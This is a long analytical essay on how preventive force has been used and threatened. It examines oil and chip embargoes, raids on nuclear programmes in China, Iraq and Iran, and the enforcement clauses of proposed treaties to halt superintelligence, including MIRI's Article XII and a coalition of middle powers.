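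North Korea did use force in this period. In March 2010 a torpedo sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan* and killed 46 sailors, and an international investigation blamed the North. Most explanations attribute the attack to the disputed sea border, where the two navies had fought the previous November, rather than to the shipping initiative.

A closer parallel to Japan came in December 2017, when the Security Council limited North Korea's imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year. North Korea called this an act of war as well. Within a few months it was holding summits with South Korea and the United States.

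North Korea had more reason to wait than Japan did. China kept supplying crude oil, and smugglers transferred fuel between ships at sea, so North Korea faced no known date when its fuel would run out. Its nuclear arsenal was growing, so it would be stronger in a few years. It also had no weakly defended oilfield to capture. A war would very probably have ended the Kim family's rule, since the United States had about 36,000 troops in South Korea in 1994 and could bomb the North from the first day. In 1941, by contrast, Germany occupied the Netherlands, and the United States had no quick way to strike back at Tokyo. Fear of destruction alone might have restrained North Korea, so its case does not show how much the lack of a deadline mattered.

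### AI chips and the Chinese laboratories

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It has relaxed and tightened the limits several times. Until recently, Chinese companies could get round them by renting computing power from data centres abroad that held the chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes a rule that closes much of this gap. Since 19 November 2026, advanced chips have needed a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

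The rule could slow Chinese developers considerably. Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign data centres, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best Kimi model trailed the best publicly available American models by only about three months on 3 December, when the rule was two weeks old. Congress was considering stricter controls that same week.

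The mechanism is weaker for chips than for oil, because running chips does not use them up. A state cut off from new chips instead falls behind other states. If two countries start with equal computing power and one doubles its own every year while the other stands still, the second will have one eighth as much as the first after three years. That is alarming only to a government that thinks AI will decide future wars. Most weapons run on older chips that China can make itself, so Chinese planners do not have to work out, as Suzuki and Tojo did, the month in which ships will stop moving.

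China also makes some of its own AI chips. If its factories improve faster than its imported chips age, it has a reason to wait, much as North Korea did while its arsenal grew. Tighter controls weaken that reason by depriving Chinese laboratories of computing power now, but also strengthen it by giving Chinese chipmakers a guaranteed market.

Chinese leaders would face the tightest deadline if they came to believe that the United States was a year or two from superintelligence and that they could not get the chips to keep up. The current controls could produce that fear because, unlike a halt that applied to everyone, they leave American developers free to expand.

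### Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, nearly all of them at one firm, TSMC. American AI companies depend on these chips. China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. People disagree about whether the chip controls make an attack more likely.

Those who think so often start from the idea of a "silicon shield", which holds that China will not attack Taiwan because it would lose the chips it buys there. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (2025) that the controls weaken this shield. If China cannot buy TSMC's best chips, it loses less if the factories are destroyed, while the United States loses as much as before. China might then see destroying the factories as a way to stop the United States from pulling ahead, which would be a preventive motive. China might also be tempted to seize the factories.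 In 2022 Chen Wenling, the chief economist of a Chinese government-linked think tank, said in a speech that China should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. Chen did not speak for the government, but the reasoning is close to Japan's in 1941.

Seizing Taiwan's chip factories would gain China far less than the oilfields gained Japan. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave the factories inoperable, because they rely on constant contact with suppliers of materials, software and spare parts in Europe, Japan and the United States, whereas oil wells are much easier to repair. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is also decades older than its chip industry, so chips are at most an additional reason to attack. The controls may also reduce an invasion's chance of success, if they slow the development of Chinese military AI.

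The controls have also left China with much of its economic reason not to attack Taiwan. China still buys many less advanced chips from Taiwan and a lot of foreign chipmaking equipment, and a war would probably end both. This seems to me the best reason to think that the present limits add little to the danger, but it does not justify a complete cut-off. Roosevelt wanted to keep some oil flowing to Japan so that he could threaten to stop it, and he lost that threat once Acheson's office had refused every permit.

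## Military strikes to stop nuclear programmes, and what other states learned

A state outside a control regime has to guess whether the coalition will bomb it. Its best evidence is how governments have enforced earlier rules. For nuclear weapons, that record includes air raids, sabotage, an invasion and a war in Iran that had not ended by December 2026. If the state's leaders conclude that cooperating with inspectors did not keep others safe, they will have little faith in a new regime's promises.

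### When states attack, and whether it works

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, gathered the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that a government was more likely to do either if it had fought the other state before, if that state was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policy interests. In 2020, Fox and colleagues reproduced the result on past fighting from the original data and code, which confirms the calculations but not the judgement behind each case.

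Attacks are rare. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen since 1941 on states without nuclear weapons, and all the targets were non-democracies. Most came during wars that had started for other reasons. For example, Allied commandos, bombers and saboteurs attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway from 1942 to 1944, and Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s. Past fighting matters because it makes a rival's bomb look like a threat to survival. Algeria may have wanted a bomb, but Israel never raided its nuclear plants, and Fuhrmann thinks this was partly because the two countries had not fought a major war.

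Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the risk of retaliation and the prospect of foreign condemnation did not deter attackers. But such concerns have held back some governments. India dropped a plan to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s partly because officials feared condemnation. In 2007 George W. Bush turned down Israel's request to bomb a Syrian reactor because he expected "severe blowback", and Israel bombed it instead. A possible explanation is that the countries best able to retaliate are also the ones whose nuclear weapons would be most frightening. The reasons for and against attacking them would then grow stronger together, and their effects would be hard to separate statistically with so few cases.

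"Attacking the Atom" (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines whether attacks on nuclear programmes work, using 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007. Peacetime raids delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime raids were less effective because the bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important plants were. The evidence on peacetime raids is thin, since Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, counted only two up to then, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

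The successful raids came well before the target was close to having a bomb. Bas and Coe found that governments are more likely to attack when their intelligence agencies think the target is close to having one, so they tend to attack when a raid does the least good. Early raids are also the hardest to justify under the law on self-defence.

### China's bomb, 1963 and 1964

Mao Zedong ordered a full-scale nuclear weapons programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show how close Washington came to attacking the programme.

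Efforts to control nuclear testing were linked to these plans from the start. In January 1963 President Kennedy told his National Security Council that the main purpose of the test-ban talks with Moscow was to halt or delay a Chinese bomb. China was clearly not going to sign. The head of Kennedy's arms control agency later recalled the president wondering aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese plants.

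That April the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to force China to accept a test ban, including sabotage, a blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, conventional bombing and a tactical nuclear weapon. But General Curtis LeMay called the open use of force unrealistic in his covering memo, since China might sign under pressure and then break the treaty. The chiefs thought bombing would be much safer if the Soviet Union went along with it, because China might then give in quickly instead of escalating.

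Soviet leaders would not discuss joint action against China's nuclear programme. In May 1963 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, raised the programme with the Soviet ambassador, who complained instead about American plans for a shared NATO nuclear force. In July Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev replied that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained". He could hardly have plotted with Americans against another communist state, however bad his relations with China had become. Six years later the Soviet Union considered striking China's nuclear sites.

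The United States then considered acting against China's nuclear programme without Khrushchev. In September 1963 Kennedy discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, and asked whether China would shoot down aircraft carrying 300 to 500 men so far inland. By mid-December, after Kennedy's death, the Joint Chiefs had finished a plan for conventional bombing. It needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack as well. Bundy wrote years later that there had been only "talk, not serious planning or real intent". The bombing plan makes it hard to believe that there was no serious planning, though historians still disagree about what Kennedy intended.

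Robert Johnson, a State Department official, made the best case against attacking China's nuclear programme. He argued in 1963 that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia, because American forces could strike China while China could not reach the United States. If he was right, there would be no power shift to justify a preventive attack. In April 1964 he added that a raid might miss undiscovered plants, would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years, and would drive it underground. China might also retaliate against Taiwan.

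Johnson also thought foreign opinion might tolerate a raid if China was openly violating worldwide arms control agreements, but he expected China to test a bomb before anyone could negotiate them. A state outside an arms control agreement could conclude from this that new rules may give its enemies a new justification for attacking it.

On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided, with his approval, that it was better to let China test than to attack without provocation. An election was weeks away, and the president did not want a wider war in Asia. Ten days later Bundy again sounded out the Soviet ambassador, who treated the Chinese bomb as a settled fact. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October.

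The explosion showed that American analysts had been wrong about how China would make its bomb. They had assumed that it would use plutonium, and had identified a plant at Baotou as the source. China had instead used enriched uranium from Lanzhou, a plant that Robert Johnson had thought might never be finished. A raid on Baotou could have started a war without stopping the test.

### Iraq from Osirak to the invasion

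Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in an air strike in June 1981. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, concludes that the raid triggered a secret nuclear weapons programme that had not existed before. The raid also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but despite great inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later.

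A raid can succeed for a while and then backfire. Suppose, hypothetically, that a country has a 30 percent chance of starting a weapons programme and would need five years to finish it. Bombing its reactor adds four years but raises the chance that it tries to 90 percent. After eight years the raid looks successful, because the country cannot have a bomb yet and would otherwise have had a 30 percent chance of one. After nine years the country has a 90 percent chance of having a bomb, compared with 30 percent if the reactor had not been bombed.

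Defenders of the raid can answer that an intact reactor might have given Saddam Hussein plutonium before he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary during the Gulf War, thanked the Israeli pilots for making the American job easier. Fuhrmann and Kreps also note that France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme after the raid, which deprived Iraq of its main supplier. But the longer delay claimed for the raid depended on other governments, and the Gulf War finally interrupted the secret programme.

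American aircraft bombed Iraq's known nuclear sites in 1991. Many bombs missed, and some plants survived because the United States did not know about or could not locate them. The bombing did not eliminate the programme. UN inspectors, acting under the Security Council's disarmament order, then found and dismantled it over several years despite constant Iraqi obstruction. Force was sometimes used to support the inspections, as in January 1993, when the United States fired cruise missiles at a uranium enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah to punish Iraq for failing to cooperate fully.

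Iraq got little in return for disarming. In 1998 the US Congress made it American policy to support removing Saddam, which gave him less reason to expect full compliance to end the pressure. The inspectors left that December, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return until November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

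Saddam shares the blame for the misjudgement. He had hidden weapons and documents in the early 1990s, and he later left some doubt about whether Iraq had disarmed, partly to frighten Iran. Foreign governments could conclude from Iraq either that disarming does not bring safety or that a state has to disarm openly enough for its enemies to believe it.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran seems to have learned from the raids on Iraq and Syria to avoid having one vital target. Fuhrmann and Kreps pointed out in 2012 that it had spread its nuclear work over many sites and might have others that it had not declared. They also thought an attack on these sites less likely than the press suggested, because Iran and Israel had no history of open war. In April 2024 Iran fired missiles and drones directly at Israel for the first time. By their theory, this made an attack on Iran's nuclear sites more likely.

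On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was violating its safeguards obligations, the rules that let inspectors account for nuclear material. The same day, Iran declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The board's finding probably did not cause the attack, since Israel had been preparing for months and President Trump's 60-day deadline for a nuclear deal had just passed. Still, other governments saw the attack begin one day after the IAEA ruled against Iran.

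American bombers joined in on 22 June. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and the fighting stopped after twelve days. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. A leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, while the Pentagon said in July 2025 that it was one to two years.

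Both estimates are hard to check because Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. Its last known stock included 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is a short technical step from weapons grade and could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the IAEA should normally verify such material every month but has not done so since the bombing. The agency does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is.

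The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. They mainly targeted command posts, air defences, airfields, and missile and drone sites. Reports differ on whether they also bombed nuclear facilities. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* says this war has hit them, whereas The Jerusalem Post says there have been no major strikes on them since June 2025. Both could be right if the later damage was small.

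Iran's retaliation was much wider this time. It closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the world's oil, and attacked several Gulf states. In March its drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and the Revolutionary Guards then published a list of dozens of sites belonging to Microsoft, Google and other American companies. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) calls the drone strikes the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres. The drone strikes did not stop the American campaign, but they showed that a country without nuclear weapons can damage a stronger enemy's computing hardware if some of it is within range.

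A ceasefire that began on 8 April broke down on 8 July. By around then, the war had killed thousands of people across the region. In mid-November, Euronews judged that the US midterm results had made another full-scale attack less likely for the moment. A few days later, the Jerusalem Post reported growing speculation about new strikes, with peace talks deadlocked.

Iran argues that it cannot reopen its sites because the United States sits on the IAEA's board and could use what inspectors learn to choose targets. Soviet officials had the same reason to fear Baruch's inspectors. The argument is convenient for Iran, since keeping inspectors out also hides whatever is left of the programme, and the Western powers accuse Iran of "stonewalling". But it has some basis, because Trump has publicly threatened more attacks and Washington is offering up to $20 million for information about the programme.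 A third party could perhaps hold the most sensitive details, but Iran would have to trust it during a war.

Members of Iran's parliament have pushed to leave the NPT since at least 20 September, when they submitted a withdrawal bill, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). The debate also covers nuclear doctrine. Iran's official rejection of nuclear weapons rested largely on a religious ruling by Khamenei, whom the attackers killed.

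### Did other states learn to arm quickly and hide?

Commentators often say that governments learn from these cases to get a bomb as fast as they can and keep the work secret. This looks convincing if one compares three countries that did not have the bomb with one that built it.

| Country | What it did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Ended its nuclear programme in 1991; readmitted inspectors in 2002 | Invasion in 2003 |
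| Libya | Gave up its nuclear equipment after December 2003 | NATO-led air campaign in 2011, which helped rebels overthrow the government |
| Iran | Enriched uranium close to weapons grade, with no known bomb | Attacks in 2025 and 2026 |
| North Korea | Announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003; tested a bomb in 2006 | Sanctions and threats, but no invasion or air campaign |

In March 2011, while NATO aircraft were bombing Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the West had persuaded Libya to disarm in order to attack it. Rebels killed Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, that October. These events made later American offers of security in exchange for disarmament less credible to North Korea.

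The comparison between Libya and North Korea is weaker than it looks. North Korea avoided an attack in 1994, when it had at most enough plutonium for a bomb or two, largely because a war would have devastated South Korea. William Perry, then the US defence secretary, later said that Washington had been ready to risk war to stop the programme. North Korea's conventional forces may have protected it when it was most exposed, and Libya had nothing comparable. Libya was also far from a working weapon in 2003, and if it had continued its programme, it might have been attacked before it had a bomb to deter an attack.

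Few countries can follow the advice to arm quickly, because a nuclear programme takes years, which gives enemies time to attack. Secrecy does not always protect a programme either. Syria secretly built a reactor with North Korean help, but Israel found and destroyed it before it was running. Iraq's later secrecy helped convince the United States that Iraq still had something to hide.

Force, or the fear of it, has also made some governments stop. Syria bulldozed the ruins of its reactor and has not openly rebuilt it. In 2007 American intelligence agencies judged that Iran had halted its organised work on nuclear weapons in autumn 2003, mainly because of international pressure. American troops had occupied neighbouring Iraq that spring. Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear weapons programme, days after American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein.

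These cases do not show that threats work by themselves. Libya wanted relief from sanctions and had been talking to Britain and the United States for years. Western governments had also recently intercepted a ship carrying parts for its enrichment programme. Iran stopped designing weapons but kept building the enrichment plants that would bring it close to a bomb. North Korea's 1994 freeze followed both threats and rewards. Threats seem to have worked best when the other side could expect something in return for giving in, and the later attacks on Libya and Iran have made such promises harder to believe.

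None of these governments attacked first when faced with a possible enforcement strike. Iraq hid its work after 1981, Iran dispersed its plants and built missiles, and North Korea built a bomb. Some did want revenge. After the Osirak raid, Libya looked for partners to bomb Israel's Dimona reactor, but Iraq and the Soviet Union showed little interest. In 1991 Iraq fired missiles at Dimona and missed by a wide margin. All of these governments were much weaker than the countries they feared, so a first strike would have brought on the war they hoped to avoid. Their restraint is poor evidence of what a great power would do if it expected a strike.

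## What proposed AI agreements say about force against outsiders

Some people who want to halt superintelligence would have an international agreement explicitly permit attacks on countries that refuse to join, so that governments know in advance what might happen if they stay out. The NPT gives its members no such permission, so governments that attacked nuclear sites had to justify the attacks on other grounds.

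### Yudkowsky's airstrike

The idea reached a wide audience in March 2023, when *TIME* published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. He wanted governments to shut down all large clusters of AI chips, cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and lower the cap as training methods improve. Governments and militaries would not be exempt. He wrote that other countries should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement was building a cluster. He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs.

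Some of the press read this as a preference for nuclear war, as in Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. Yudkowsky replied that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons first, against a country that refused to sign or against a data centre. On that reading, the nuclear danger would come from the target's retaliation for a conventional strike. He also argued that every effective law or treaty ultimately depends on force, and that its advocates should admit the harm that force can do.

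One critic imagined the roles reversed, with China telling the United States to dismantle OpenAI within six months or have its data centres in Silicon Valley bombed. The United States would almost certainly refuse, partly because giving in would invite further demands, and it would probably speed up its research and hide its data centres. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that a strike would not be blackmail, since it would be meant to remove the data centre, not to extract concessions. They added that a world that had agreed to such a treaty would think very differently about AI. That is a fair answer for the treaty's members, but a state may well stay outside because it does not share their fears.

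### What the MIRI agreement would forbid

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* put the idea into treaty language in November 2025. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that other countries could join. These two countries would at first be the only members of the coalition's Executive Council, which would decide by consensus.

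Under the main limits, members could not use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations to train a new model, or more than 10^23 to modify an old one. A run above 10^22 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. MIRI chose low limits because better algorithms get more out of the same computing power. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model that took about 3 × 10^24.

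Members would also have 120 days to move every large group of AI chips into declared, monitored buildings and to register its location. A group counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half capacity, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so owners of smaller groups could hardly break the main limit unnoticed.

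A country that stayed outside the coalition would lose the chance to build superintelligence and much of its access to advanced chips. Members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips or the machines that make them. They would need permission to sell it any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology, which factories have used since about 2011, or anything more advanced. The country could still rent AI chips in the coalition's monitored data centres, though the notes to the agreement suggest that members could ban that too. MIRI also wants people who do dangerous AI research to know that they could be arrested even if they move outside the coalition.

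### Article XII

Article XII of the agreement covers force, which it calls "Protective Actions". A member may act on credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the coalition, is doing or is about to do work aimed at superintelligence. Except in emergencies, members must first try other measures such as trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that they may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or destroy them by military force.

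The article also limits the use of force. The attack must be necessary and proportionate, and must spare civilians where practical. The attacker may not use it as a pretext to annex territory or overthrow a government. It must publicly explain what it is attacking and what would make it stop. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ended, once the target has surrendered or destroyed the chips, or once the attacker decides that the danger has passed.

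Other members promise not to treat such an attack as aggression and not to retaliate, even with sanctions. A member with an ally outside the coalition would therefore have to give up its right to help that ally after an attack that met the article's conditions. Outsiders would then have reason to doubt any alliance they had with a member.

Article XII bases the use of force on the right of self-defence under the UN Charter and states that self-defence may require "pre-emptive" action. But most of the attacks it allows would be preventive rather than pre-emptive, because a state can break the computing limits years before it could build a superintelligence. Members can promise one another not to object to such attacks, but they cannot waive the rights of states outside the agreement.

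The precedents MIRI lists are weaker than they look. They include the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in June 2025. These were government actions, and lawyers dispute whether most of them were legal. The only legal text on the list that authorises force is Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which leaves the decision to the Security Council rather than to any state that thinks its evidence is credible.

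### Why write force into the text

MIRI's notes acknowledge that the agreement could leave force unmentioned, as similar treaties often do, but give two reasons for spelling it out. The agreement depends on deterrence, which works better if everyone knows what will happen to a violator. A written rule can also contain limits, whereas an unwritten understanding leaves each government to decide how much force to use. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that states aware of the danger may attack even without an agreement, and presents the agreement as a way to avoid that by giving them inspections, a procedure for disputes and an orderly way to withdraw.

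The second reason is stronger. If the United States and China came to believe that a foreign project might kill everyone, they would probably consider bombing it whether or not a treaty allowed it. A rule against conquest and a duty to name the target would at least give the victim commitments to hold them to.

The deterrence argument conflicts with another MIRI essay from the same month. *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, such as Churchill and Stalin, and argues that such alliances exist to defeat a threat, not to deter it. It argues that some powerful actors want superintelligence too much to be deterred, so the coalition has to make it impossible to build. A footnote adds that it may be enough for worried governments to fear that such actors exist.

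The two arguments can be combined, with the coalition deterring most governments and defeating the rest. If the coalition relies on deterrence, a state outside it can stay safe by not training large models. But if the coalition must make superintelligence impossible, the state's chips are a danger however it uses them, and its restraint protects it only as long as others believe it will continue.

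### The book's draft and the later agreement

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, had published an earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, with their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft warns that its writers are not policymakers and do not know international law well. Its article on force is almost word for word the same as the later version's, as are its limits on training and chips. The two versions differ mainly in who runs the system.

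| | Draft published with the book | MIRI agreement, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council | The United States and China at first |
| How the council decides | Mostly by majority vote | By consensus |
| Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | May go ahead if the agency does not reply within 30 days | Need approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
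| Information about those runs | Stays with the agency unless it finds a violation | Goes to Washington and Beijing |
| Amendments | Any member can block them | The council can adopt them for everyone |

The later version is a worse offer for most countries, because a government that joined would accept rules that two foreign powers could rewrite without its consent. Russia, Britain and France would also lose the council seats that the first version gave them, unless the founders chose to add them. MIRI expects such countries to join only if membership serves their interests, and leaves seats to negotiation.

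The later version may still be more realistic. The United States and China are unlikely to let a majority of other states decide whether their own laboratories are breaking the rules. Two governments can also agree on a quick response to cheating more easily than fifteen can.

Both texts make it very hard to leave. A member must give 12 months' notice, four times as long as under the NPT. During that year it must send its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to a place the council approves, or make them permanently unusable. MIRI admits it found no real precedent for this. After withdrawing, the state remains open to attack under Article XII if there is credible evidence that it is pursuing superintelligence. These rules are meant to make an attack unnecessary by first taking away the means of breakout. But a government that expected this would want to rebuild in secret before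 giving notice, or refuse to join at all.

### A coalition of middle powers

Under another proposal, middle powers would sign a treaty without waiting for the United States and China to agree. The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. Until then, no member would have to confront a superpower. The population threshold is harder to meet, because the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together produce more than a fifth of world output but have only about a tenth of its people. The coalition would therefore need India or several other large developing countries.

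Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and limit imports of AI services from them. They would also agree on a series of red lines for AI research, each with its own penalty. As an outsider's work became more dangerous, the penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. All members would impose each penalty together, so that the target knew what to expect and could not easily retaliate against a single member.

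In extreme cases, the members would treat AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence against it. This goes further than Article XII in one respect, by trying to define away the reason preventive strikes are illegal, which is that no attack is imminent. The drafters justify this by arguing that whoever automates AI research first will gain a lead that only grows, so nobody could strike back later as they could in a nuclear stand-off.

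Proponents of an AI agreement hope force will not be necessary. Each superpower could isolate its rival by joining first, and the last one outside would face the rest of the world alone. But proponents accept that sanctions may fail if a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach, because it might then bear enormous losses for a chance of total victory. Heavy penalties for leaving might keep members from giving in to private pressure from Washington, but would make hesitant countries even less willing to join.

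### A data centre that its owner calls civilian

Suppose that a nuclear-armed state has stayed outside the agreement and runs a data centre with the computing power of 50,000 H100s. Its government says, truthfully, that the site serves hospitals and weather forecasters and runs a national-language chatbot that engineers retrain every few months.

Under the MIRI agreement, the coalition would find the site quickly. MIRI thinks intelligence services could probably locate data centres as small as 10,000 H100s from their size, heat and electricity use. These signs would not show whether the chips were running old models, which the agreement permits, or training new ones. Inspectors would need to get inside to tell the difference reliably.

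The coalition would stop selling chips to the state, if it had not already done so. Like any chip embargo, this would put little immediate pressure on the government. The council could then ask for information or an inspection. A member would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but a state outside the agreement could refuse.

If the government did let them in, the inspectors would find that retraining the chatbot takes more than 10^24 operations. Under Article II of the agreement, anyone who breaks the training limits without the coalition's approval is assumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so an honest account of the chatbot would count against the government. Even if the government stopped the retraining, Article I would still ban large unsupervised clusters and allow only members to have supervised ones. The state would therefore have to join the agreement to keep its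 data centre, even if it showed that the site was harmless.

Sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council would come next. Russia could veto any resolution if it were the state in question, but India or Pakistan could not. Two of the council's five vetoes would belong to the coalition's founders.

The coalition could skip these steps in an emergency, and the computing limits make it easy to claim one. At half capacity, 50,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in less than six hours, but the agreement gives a member accused of cheating five days to explain itself. The urgency is partly artificial, because models trained with 10^24 operations have been in use for years without causing a catastrophe. A run a thousand times larger would take the same site almost eight months, which is plenty of time for diplomacy, but Article XII doesn't require members to wait that long.

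The coalition would not have to vote before an attack. Article XII gives "a State Party" the right to use force, so any member could attack if it considered its evidence credible. If Pakistan had joined and India had not, Pakistan could cite the article to justify bombing an Indian data centre. The council would review the attack only afterwards. Because the council acts by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. Under the book's draft, either would have only one vote in fifteen. Under either draft, a non-member that was bombed could not bring a complaint, because only members can use the dispute procedure.

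Article XII makes no exception for nuclear-armed states and does not mention how they might respond. Its ban on retaliation binds only members. An attack would have to stop if the targeted state gave up its chips, but the text does not guarantee their return or the state's protection from other enemies afterwards.

If the government joined instead, it could keep the data centre, and its companies could keep owning the chips. In return, American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve its larger training runs, and the agreement allows for devices that would let the council switch the chips off remotely. The chatbot would get much less retraining. Membership would not fully protect the state, because Article XII also applies to members, but the state would have five days to answer an accusation.

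The middle-power coalition, by contrast, would impose trade restrictions on the state as soon as the treaty took effect, simply because it had not joined. Further penalties would depend on whether the state's research had crossed one of the agreed red lines. The hospital and weather work presumably would not have, but the chatbot might, depending on where the lines were. The coalition would have the same difficulty seeing inside the data centre, and without the United States and China it would have fewer spies and satellites.

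If the members decided that the state had crossed a line, they would raise the penalties together. The state could predict each step better than under Article XII, and could avoid the next one by stopping the research or joining the inspection system. An attack would be much less likely, because few middle powers could destroy a defended data centre in a nuclear-armed country and survive the retaliation. The embargo would be the greater danger. Complete economic isolation would cut off fuel, food and spare parts as well as chips, and a government running short of them could face a deadline to act before they ran out, as Japan did in 1941.

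## Deterring and compelling states that have nuclear weapons

A coalition that wants a nuclear-armed outsider to shut down a data centre will have to threaten or attack the outsider, which can threaten the coalition in return. Some of these threats are much more credible than others.

### Demands to refrain and demands to stop

Thomas Schelling gave the standard account of the difference between deterrence and compellence in *Arms and Influence* (1966). A state that deters announces what it will do if its opponent crosses a line, and then waits, for decades if necessary. A state that compels wants its opponent to act, so it usually has to start something harmful, such as a blockade or a bombing campaign, and keep it up until the opponent gives way.

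Compellence needs a deadline, because otherwise the opponent can promise to comply and then delay indefinitely. It also needs a believable promise that compliance will end the pressure and not lead to further demands. Complying is humiliating too, because a government that dismantles a programme backs down in front of its own generals, whereas one that obeys a deterrent threat can say it never meant to cross the line.

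A demand to stop an existing programme is therefore compellence. A cap on AI models set above anything that exists today would only require governments to refrain from exceeding it. The MIRI agreement would require more, since many countries already own chip clusters that they would have to register, move or give up.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 involved threats both to deter and to compel. President Kennedy's naval blockade could stop new Soviet missiles from arriving, but it could not remove the ones already in Cuba. To get those removed, he had to threaten an attack within days, promise not to invade Cuba, and secretly agree to take American missiles out of Turkey.

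### How often compellent threats work

In "Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail" (2013), the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether nuclear weapons help states compel others, using just over 200 compellent military threats made between 1918 and 2001. Threats by nuclear-armed states succeeded about 20 percent of the time, compared with about 32 percent for other states. After allowing for other differences between the cases, they found no reliable advantage from having nuclear weapons.

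Their explanation is that nuclear weapons are poor tools for taking things. An army can seize a disputed province, but a nuclear strike would ruin it. The attacker would also suffer huge political damage for using such a weapon over anything less than its own survival, so the target tends not to believe the threat. A nuclear threat is much more believable from a government that is about to lose its country.

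A familiar weakness of the comparison is that it covers only threats that governments made. Weak states may give in to nuclear powers before anyone threatens them, and nuclear powers may make bolder demands. Matthew Kroenig's "Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve" (2013) found that when two nuclear-armed states faced each other in a crisis, the one with more warheads got its way more often. But Kroenig counted every kind of success, including successful deterrence, so both findings can be right.

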